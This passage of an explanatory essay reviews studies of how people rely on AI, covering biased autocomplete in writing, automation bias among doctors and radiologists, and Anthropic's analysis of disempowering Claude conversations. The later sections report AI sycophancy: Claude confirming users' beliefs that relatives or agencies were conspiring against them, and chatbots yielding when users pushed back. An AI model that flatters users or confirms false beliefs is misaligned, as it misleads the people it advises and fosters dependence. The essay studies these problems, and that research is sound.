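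A model can also be biased without anyone intending it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) gave 36 Indians and 29 Americans an autocomplete that ran on GPT-4o and whose instructions mentioned neither country. Another 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote unaided. All of them wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

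The first food the autocomplete suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most people ignored these suggestions. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI wrote about Christmas, as did five of the 36 who used it, nearly the same share. Sushi appeared in three of the Indians' essays written with AI and in none written without AI.

The effect on style was clearer. Agarwal and colleagues scored the similarity of pairs of essays, with a maximum score of 1. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's was 0.48 when both wrote alone and 0.54 when both used AI. The increase might only reflect the text the AI had supplied, which made up about half of the Indians' essays and two-fifths of the Americans'. The researchers therefore compared AI users from each country with unaided writers from the other. The AI made Indians'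 essays more like those of unaided Americans (an effect size of 0.22) and, to a lesser extent, Americans' essays more like those of unaided Indians (0.12).

Essays written with AI lost some detail. An Indian writing alone about the festival of Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while one writing with AI mentioned new clothes, gifts and "joyous celebrations". Even emails requesting leave became harder to tell apart by country. A simple statistical program identified the writer's country 82.9% of the time for emails written without AI and 60% of the time for those written with it. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time.

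The groups are small, and the similarity scores make the evidence look stronger than it is because each essay appears in dozens of pairs. The study also did not measure whether participants' tastes changed. But it does show that writers who override most suggestions may still rely heavily on the AI. Participants rejected or typed past seven out of eight suggestions, many within half a second, and still took around half their text from the AI.

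### Whose essay is it?

People who let a chatbot write for them often say that the result isn't theirs. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three equal groups, which wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Each person worked under the same conditions in all three sessions. The ChatGPT users reported the least ownership of their essays and the unaided writers the most. The ChatGPT users also had more trouble quoting from what they had written minutes earlier. Scalp electrodes showed that signals from different parts of the head were least closely coupled in the ChatGPT group, which the researchers interpreted as weaker mental engagement.

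In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions. Former ChatGPT users wrote without tools, and people who had written without tools used ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues report that the former ChatGPT users still showed reduced coupling, and they warn of an accumulating "cognitive debt". This test of removing the assistant lacked a comparison group of people who wrote unaided in every session, because everyone who returned from the unaided group switched to ChatGPT. Participants also wrote on topics they had seen before, so familiarity could have affected the results.

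In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise the problem of familiar topics and several others. They calculate that the study needed about 159 people, although that figure assumes a demanding 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The study's researchers ran up to 1,000 analyses of the brain recordings without clearly explaining how they corrected for so many, and weaker coupling may reflect a different strategy or lower motivation rather than less thought. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the last session. The difference in quoting during the earlier sessions is better supported, but remembering one's exact words is a narrow measure of learning. The search-engine group did no worse on it than the unaided writers, which counts against the idea that any outside help creates a debt. The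 researchers call their findings preliminary on the study's project page. The findings do not establish that using ChatGPT damaged anyone's ability to write, and in a separate experiment with undergraduates, AI users wrote better essays and learned more.

The low sense of ownership is easier to accept, though it may simply be accurate. As Stanković and colleagues point out, people who had ChatGPT produce much of an essay may feel less like its author because they wrote less of it. The autocomplete writers, by contrast, felt in charge even though the assistant was influencing which ideas they wrote about. They typed most of their text themselves and adapted the rest to their own voice.

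Ownership may also depend on how much help a writer gets and when. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), Christenson, de Langis and colleagues randomly assigned 24 students to write an essay with no AI, with unlimited use of a chatbot, or with at most three requests to a chatbot that gave short, general guidance. The essays were of similar quality. Five of the eight students with limited access would have submitted the essay as their own independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. Even if the gap is real, the cap on requests may not explain it, because the limited chatbot also gave a different kind of help.

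The students with limited access used more of their requests for major revisions, while those with unlimited access used more for small corrections. The unlimited group also took the longest, averaging 30 minutes, compared with 28 for the limited group and 22.5 for the students without AI.

A larger trial could assign people to use AI only for an outline, only for feedback or for a full draft. For now, the evidence on stages comes mainly from what writers choose to do. In interviews for *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), students who wanted to learn from an assignment said they used AI heavily while exploring a topic but little or not at all while drafting, to protect their authorship. This keeps the sentences their own, but the autocomplete experiments suggest that ideas are easiest to influence at the stage when these students use AI most. Naaman told Science News that he does the reverse, writing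 down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help so that he at least knows the seed of the idea is his.

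## Doctors who receive a diagnosis from an AI

Participants in the puzzle and writing experiments were not experts in the subjects they were asked about. If expertise protects judgement, the effect should appear in doctors.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. For each case they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) or ignore it. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

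According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors offered unaltered chatbot advice averaged 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, while those offered advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors. NEJM Clinician reports that consulting the chatbot was voluntary and that about 70% of participants in each group did so.

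These averages understate the damage because the AI made no error in three of the misled group's six cases. If both groups did equally well on those, the 14-point gap amounts to about 28 points on the other three. But both groups had an AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice that the misled doctors didn't get, and the trial cannot show whether they did worse than they would have alone. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that did measure unaided accuracy, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below that level.

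Everyone in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The course therefore did not prevent the harm, but it may have reduced it.

### How much experience helps

In an experiment Sánchez recounts, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

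| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists were considerably more accurate, but even the most experienced rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. A hospital whose AI is usually reliable could therefore find its newest radiologists about as accurate as its most senior ones, and not learn which of them can catch an error until the AI makes one.

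A smaller study of breast imaging, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that training protects doctors. It compared 20 residents at two levels of training and reported an odds ratio of 0.09 in favour of the more advanced group. The estimate is rough because the sample was so small, and the residents judged written descriptions of images.

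The problem is probably not specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount whichever source was named. Automation bias may largely be the ordinary habit of trusting an adviser who seems competent.

An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers typically found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. An override rate does not measure this kind of failure, because the AI made no suggestion for the readers to reject.

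All these experiments contained far more AI errors than a clinic would normally see. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, while 477 readings went from a wrong diagnosis without it to a right one with it. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard breast screening. Sánchez reports that AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%, with no increase in cancers diagnosed between screenings. Patients can therefore benefit overall even when automation bias is strong in the cases an AI gets wrong.

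### Good advice that doctors do not use

Doctors can also make mistakes by rejecting an AI that is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, and the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference ran from −4 to +8 points. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access to GPT-4 didn't save much time either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives averages of 519 seconds per case with it and 565 without.

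Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial did not test these explanations. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and many of the physicians were probably new to using a chatbot for diagnosis.

Later trials found more benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second opinions, summarises two of them. In the first, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the second, by Everett and colleagues in 2026, some doctors saw the AI's opinion first and others used it as a second opinion. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources. Doctors with an AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

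Experiments in other fields show the same pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did much better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

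People working with an AI tended to do better than either alone if the people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone if the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's answer. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved choosing between options, such as diagnosis. The average effect was positive for tasks that involved creating content, but there were too few results to be sure of a gain.

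The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most used older systems than today's chatbots. But according to the trade magazine Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that doctors working with an AI did no better than the AI alone.

The same article attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust advice from a computer even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the topic find this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Expertise therefore helps doctors notice wrong advice but also makes them more likely to dismiss correct advice. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians trusted some incorrect outputs and distrusted some correct ones. They made fewer of these errors with an AI agent whose use of tools they could verify than with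 a model that only reasoned.

### When the AI is the better diagnostician

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that receives the patient's file in stages. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system imitates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient, which tests to order and what to conclude from each result. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier report on the project, describes a benchmark that puts humans and AI systems through the same step-by-step encounters.

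On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO made the correct diagnosis 83% of the time. Generalist physicians were correct 36% of the time with textbooks and internet search and 22% without them, according to Park Jeong-min's report for the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). On emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a different emergency-room study in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%.

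The comparison on the hardest cases favors the AI because a hospital would normally send such patients to specialists or a team. The test was also a simulation, as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) stresses. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. Still, many patients see a generalist first, and the gap in performance creates a dilemma for that doctor.

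Suppose that a doctor using MAI-DxO is as accurate on her own as the doctors with reference materials, and that her mistakes are independent of the AI's. In 100 very hard cases, only the AI would be right in about 53 (0.83 × 0.64 × 100), and only the doctor in about 6 (0.17 × 0.36 × 100). If she always chose her own diagnosis over the AI's, she would correct about six of its mistakes but misdiagnose about 53 patients it had diagnosed correctly.

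She would do better by choosing when to override. Let *w* be the share of the six cases in which she rejects the AI's wrong advice, and *r* the share of the 53 in which she rejects its right advice. Her overrides help patients on balance only if

*w* / *r* > (cases only the AI gets right) / (cases only the doctor gets right).

The right-hand side is about 9 for the very hard cases, so even if she caught all six errors, she would do more harm than good by rejecting more than about 11% of the right advice. For the emergency cases, the ratio is about 4.5 and the limit is about 22%. The doctor's mistakes and the AI's are unlikely to be fully independent. The doctor may also struggle with the cases the AI gets wrong, which would make overriding it less worthwhile. But a doctor at the bedside may notice things that aren't in the AI's input, which would make overriding it more worthwhile.

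In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw the answer of an AI called CORA, with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the physician adopted CORA's answer in 110 of them. In another 48, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept their answer in 31. So the physicians rejected 65% of the wrong advice and 36% of the right advice, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio would have had to be 3.6 (171 / 48) for these rejections to save as many correct answers as they lost. They saved 31 and lost 61. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA was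 right in 87.5% of the decisions, about five points more often than the physicians who had its help.

Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer. The physicians evidently took this into account, so they were not stubborn or careless.

| In the physician's judgement | Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong one | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
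|---|---|---|
| At least one source supported CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No source supported CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When no source seemed to support CORA, the physicians caught nearly all of its errors but also rejected 33 of its correct answers, so looking only at the errors would overstate their control. When a source did seem to support a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, even though they had checked the evidence, as a careful reader should. These groups are small. The physicians may also have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them, so the table does not show that citations changed their minds.

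Doctors who override the AI may therefore be exercising control and still harm patients on average. One reply is that a doctor in control would take the AI's record into account. She could defer to it on the types of case where it is right far more often than she is, and still decide which cases to hand over. This is delegation, like following a usually reliable chatbot on puzzles, so she needs to know that the AI is still as accurate as its record suggests.

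Sánchez observes that clinicians see an AI system's alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge its accuracy across a whole population. Hospitals can judge it by comparing the system's predictions with what later happened to patients. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a commercial warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

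Liability may also give doctors reasons both to follow an AI's recommendation and to reject it. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a right one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims citing the use of AI as a possible factor. An accurate diagnosis also doesn't settle what to do next, because a patient may reasonably refuse an unpleasant treatment. A doctor who goes along with that refusal isn't overriding the AI's diagnosis.

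### Answering before the AI does

*Cognitive forcing* makes people think about a problem before they can rely on an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people who chose which ingredient of a meal to replace in order to cut carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. In one design, participants had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice. In another they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third they saw it only if they asked.

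People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, although they still followed many. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this over-reliance the most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who were also more likely to resist wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's pooled results.

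Doctors, too, appear to defer more to an AI when they see its suggestion before making their own judgement. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports this effect and says it was particularly strong when an explanation came first. This is a concern for assistants that offer ideas during a consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of over-reliance among doctors who received suggestions while they were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses.

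Deferring to an AI is not always harmful. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. A trial comparing the two orders could show whether answering first improves doctors' control over their decisions only if it reported their responses to right and wrong advice separately.

Answering first does not guarantee good judgement either. All the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered before seeing CORA's advice, and they still followed some wrong advice and rejected some that was right. Since nobody saw CORA's answer first, the study cannot show whether that order would have been better or worse. A doctor who has committed to a diagnosis may well find it harder to abandon. If so, cognitive forcing would reduce her use of right advice as well as wrong.

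Requiring doctors to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's takes time, which is most obvious where they hoped to save work. A physician who needs nine minutes to reach a diagnosis must still spend most of them. Busy doctors who dislike the procedure could also type in a token answer, which would take time without making them think.

A diagnosis that the doctor makes before seeing the AI's is also useful when the AI is the better diagnostician. In Chanda and colleagues' data, when the physician's first answer matched CORA's, that shared answer was right at least 91% of the time. When the two differed, CORA was right at most 78% of the time. A hospital could use such disagreements to decide which patients need another test or a specialist's opinion, without assuming that either answer is right. If doctors see the AI's answer first and drift towards it, many of those disagreements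 will disappear.

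## Personal decisions discussed with a chatbot

Researchers can't check advice about leaving a partner, quitting a job or forgiving a brother the way they can check a diagnosis against what the patient turns out to have, because the right choice depends partly on what the person values. An adviser can mislead people about the facts of their situation, and it can also replace their priorities with its own.

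*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of both in 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic. The conversations took place on the Claude.ai website during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic.

### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are untrue to her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit her job. Claude might give her a false idea of which other jobs would suit her (reality distortion). It might lead her to weigh titles and pay above the creative work she values more (value judgement distortion). Or she might send, unchanged, a cover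 letter Claude drafted that stresses qualifications she is unsure of and leaves out her real motives (action distortion).

In the second case the AI has in effect set her goal, as it did for the manager who accepted its criteria for a good bookkeeper. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or act on her values. By this definition, someone who has satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered. Deferring to an adviser also counts only if it leads to one of the three distortions.

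Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the study mostly measures *disempowerment potential*, or whether a conversation could have these results. It rates each conversation none, mild, moderate or severe, separately for beliefs, values and actions. The rating for beliefs depends mainly on what Claude wrote. Leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected is mild, and confirming a delusion is severe. The ratings for values and actions depend largely on how much the user hands over. Asking "should I send this now?" is mild, while leaving many decisions in different areas of life to Claude is severe. A high rating for actions therefore indicates heavy delegation, and a user could get one even if her AI-written messages say exactly what she means.

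### How a model rated the conversations

AI models analysed the 1.5 million conversations, and nobody at Anthropic read them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical help, and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these and summarised the behaviour it found. Software then grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group without identifying anyone.

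To check the ratings, one person rated 50 other conversations that users had shared with Anthropic as feedback, using the three kinds of potential and four related scales. Opus matched 74% of the 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. One level is a generous margin on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" as close enough to "severe". With only one human rater, the check also doesn't show how often two people would have agreed.

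Errors matter more because severe cases are rare. Opus found severe reality distortion potential in about 1,140 conversations, which is 0.076% of the total and 1% of those that Haiku had let through. If Opus wrongly rated one in every hundred conversations it read as "severe", false alarms alone could account for the whole figure, and a check on 50 conversations is far too small to rule that out. Opus also flagged some conversations because the user seemed to treat Claude as a master, when the user had told Claude to call them "Master". The screening also missed cases, since Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential in a separate test. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their rates as precise.

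### Common in talk about relationships, rare in programming

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates are approximate. Action distortion potential is the rarest of the three at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level, which covers users who regularly hand over significant but isolated decisions. The severe rates are therefore a poor measure of how often people delegate personal decisions.

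The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential of at least one kind varied widely by subject. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

In one group of severe cases, Claude wrote people's romantic messages for them over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. In another, it confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for these responses, with requests such as "write this for me" and "am I wrong?". Users may willingly delegate the writing of their messages, but a person who asks whether she is being followed wants to know the truth.

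Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors" that they expected to make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe emotional attachment to Claude in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and extreme deference to its authority in 1 in 3,900. Disempowerment potential was generally more common where these factors were stronger. But the same model rated both the factors and disempowerment potential from the same transcript. Some of the association also comes from the definitions, since a phrase like "tell me what to do" can count as evidence of both deference and action distortion potential.

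### From potential to harm

In some conversations, later messages suggested that the potential harm had actually occurred. Opus found signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and often acted on them, in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. It found no such signs for value judgements. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

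These figures probably miss many cases, because people who regret a message have little reason to return to the conversation and say so. However, the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples for testing this part of the rating. Regret is also weak evidence that Claude was to blame, since people regret messages they wrote themselves.

A more basic gap is that transcripts don't show what people would have believed or done without the conversation. The researchers count a conversation as disempowering only if it *moves* someone towards false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or misaligned actions. A man convinced that his colleagues are plotting against him may have been just as convinced before he asked the chatbot. A friend who had heard only one side of a quarrel might also have called the partner toxic.

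Even a low rate can involve many people. If people hold 100 million chatbot conversations a day, Claude's rate applies to all of them, and the ratings are right, then 100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day have severe reality distortion potential, as Sharma and colleagues calculate. The number of people depends on how often the same people have such conversations. If the same 76,000 people have one every day, they are a small group, probably in serious trouble. If nobody has more than one a year, the total is 76,000 × 365, or nearly 28 million people a year, many of whom may be little affected. The study rated each conversation separately, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities. If half of the severe ratings are false alarms, both totals halve.

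It is doubtful that Claude's rate applies to other assistants, because they behave differently and attract different users. The study also has an obvious conflict of interest, since a company's staff studied its own product and used its own model as the judge. However, the researchers published their rating instructions, so another company could repeat the analysis on its own logs.

### Satisfied users and a rising trend

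Among Claude.ai conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential of any kind received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. This is partly because those signs included expressions of regret. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave favourable ratings, as one would expect of people who don't know they are mistaken.

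These ratings matter because AI companies use human preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Picking the replies that the program scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. Training of this kind therefore did not seem to favour them strongly, but it did little to prevent them.

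The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain the rise. But the sample contains only conversations that users chose to rate. If newer models made fewer plain mistakes, users would have complained about fewer of them, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample even if those conversations had not changed. Users may also have become more willing to talk about their troubles.

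### An adviser that takes the user's side

*Sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, was the most common source of reality distortion potential. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured it in conversations from March and April 2026. In about 6% of conversations, users asked what they should do in their personal lives, most often about health, careers, relationships or money. An automatic rater found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships.

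Sycophancy was also twice as common when users pushed back against Claude (18%) as when they didn't (9%). If a chatbot simply gives way, the user may think she has won the argument, even though she is no longer getting an independent second opinion. Anthropic used such situations to train later models, and in a test on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

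Experiments can include a comparison group, which logs lack. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model and people who used a less agreeable one. It appeared in *Science* in March 2026 (HealthDay, *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?*, 2026). Those who used the sycophantic model were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the result. Like the one-sided autocomplete, it could mislead users by leaving things out, without saying anything false.

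Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that advice on everyday dilemmas persuaded participants as much from a language model as from a human, although they considered human advisers more trustworthy. But participants seldom adopted the model's advice when it was badly justified. This is some evidence that people keep control of their decisions, at least when the advice is badly argued.

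### Acting on the advice

The best evidence on whether people act on a chatbot's advice comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of the British population in July 2025. Each participant talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight randomly assigned groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The chatbot's instructions differed between these groups in how much they stressed safety, whether they asked it to suggest specific actions, and whether they included personal details about the participant. A ninth group discussed a hobby.

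Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of participants who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two variations made no clear difference.

The 75.6% doesn't show how far the conversations changed people's behaviour. It is self-reported, and some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Some may also have already meant to do what the chatbot advised, such as walking more or updating a CV. The hobby group doesn't correct for this, since its members were reporting on different advice, such as which board game to try. Measuring the effect would have required a group with the same problems and no advice.

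More than 60% of people reported following the advice even when an automatic rater judged it high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that users fail to adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. They may be right, but people also have more reason to act when a problem is serious, and the advice was mostly sound. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter replaced those before anyone saw them. The trial therefore could not test whether people reject bad advice about their own lives, as the puzzle experiments did for arithmetic, and deliberately giving people such advice would be unethical.

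Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had talked about a hobby. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared. People who followed the advice reported feeling better than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. More motivated people may also have been more likely both to follow advice and to improve.

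The advice may still have been useful, since the study compared it with another pleasant conversation, and a good career decision may not make anyone happier within three weeks. In another experiment, *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), short chats with an AI raised people's momentary happiness more than writing in a journal did. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested longer contact in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a four-week trial in which some people discussed their emotional life and others British politics. According to Sharma and colleagues, the trial found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social health.

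A change of mind may be a better sign of a chatbot's influence than a shift in mood. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomised trial that Soh and colleagues ran first with students and then with a national sample. Participants spent ten days reflecting on their careers, either by talking with a GPT-4o agent or by doing the same activities in a journal. Those who talked to the agent ended the trial less committed to their career plans. The agent may have helped them notice weaknesses in a plan, or it may have unsettled a choice that suited them, and only they could say which, perhaps years later.

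### Fewer second opinions

Personal decisions have no established right answer, so asking another person is one of the few ways to check a chatbot's advice. Several trials from 2026 suggest that regular chatbot use makes people less inclined to ask others.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had information from a questionnaire, and a third's had no information about the user. People's stated willingness to act on the advice rose in all three groups. The first and third groups also became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The questionnaire group stayed as comfortable asking friends and experts as before, and it is unclear why. Because everyone used a chatbot, the study can't show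 how much of these changes came from the chatbot and how much from answering the same questions again.

In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked participants whether they wanted to talk about an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them one or the other for five minutes. Participants rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for the AI. But talking to the AI made them more willing to choose it in future, whichever partner they had wanted. In a 28-day study of 981 people, conducted with OpenAI, daily conversations with an AI shifted people's preferences away from humans only when the conversations were personal, a difference that repeated questioning alone would not explain.

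Sycophancy may add to the effect. After three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, participants in a trial were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). Given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

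Advice from an AI can also weaken a professional's influence. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen patients were given access to a chatbot in connection with a medical consultation, and 17% of them used it. Patients with access were less satisfied overall and reported a weaker intention to follow the doctor's advice, though some of these estimates are imprecise. A patient who uses a chatbot to question her doctor may be taking more control of her treatment, or she may be deferring to the chatbot instead of the doctor. Which of these is happening depends on whether she can judge what the chatbot told her, and the survey did not measure that.

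## Students who practise with an AI and are tested without it

A removal test can show whether a person who follows a chatbot's advice today could manage without it tomorrow. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited through the online research platform Prolific.

### Fractions with the answer in a sidebar

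In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 increasingly hard fraction problems, from 5/6 − 1/3 and the like to three-step calculations. Slightly more than half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After the twelfth problem, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. Throughout, participants saw the correct solution after a wrong answer and could skip any problem. They earned the same amount whatever their score.

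The second experiment repeated the first with 667 people, 11 practice problems and a stricter design. In the third, 201 people answered multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts, such as two views on whether video-game tournaments count as sport. They answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three without it.

People with the AI did better while they had it. Once it was gone, they did worse than people who had practised alone.

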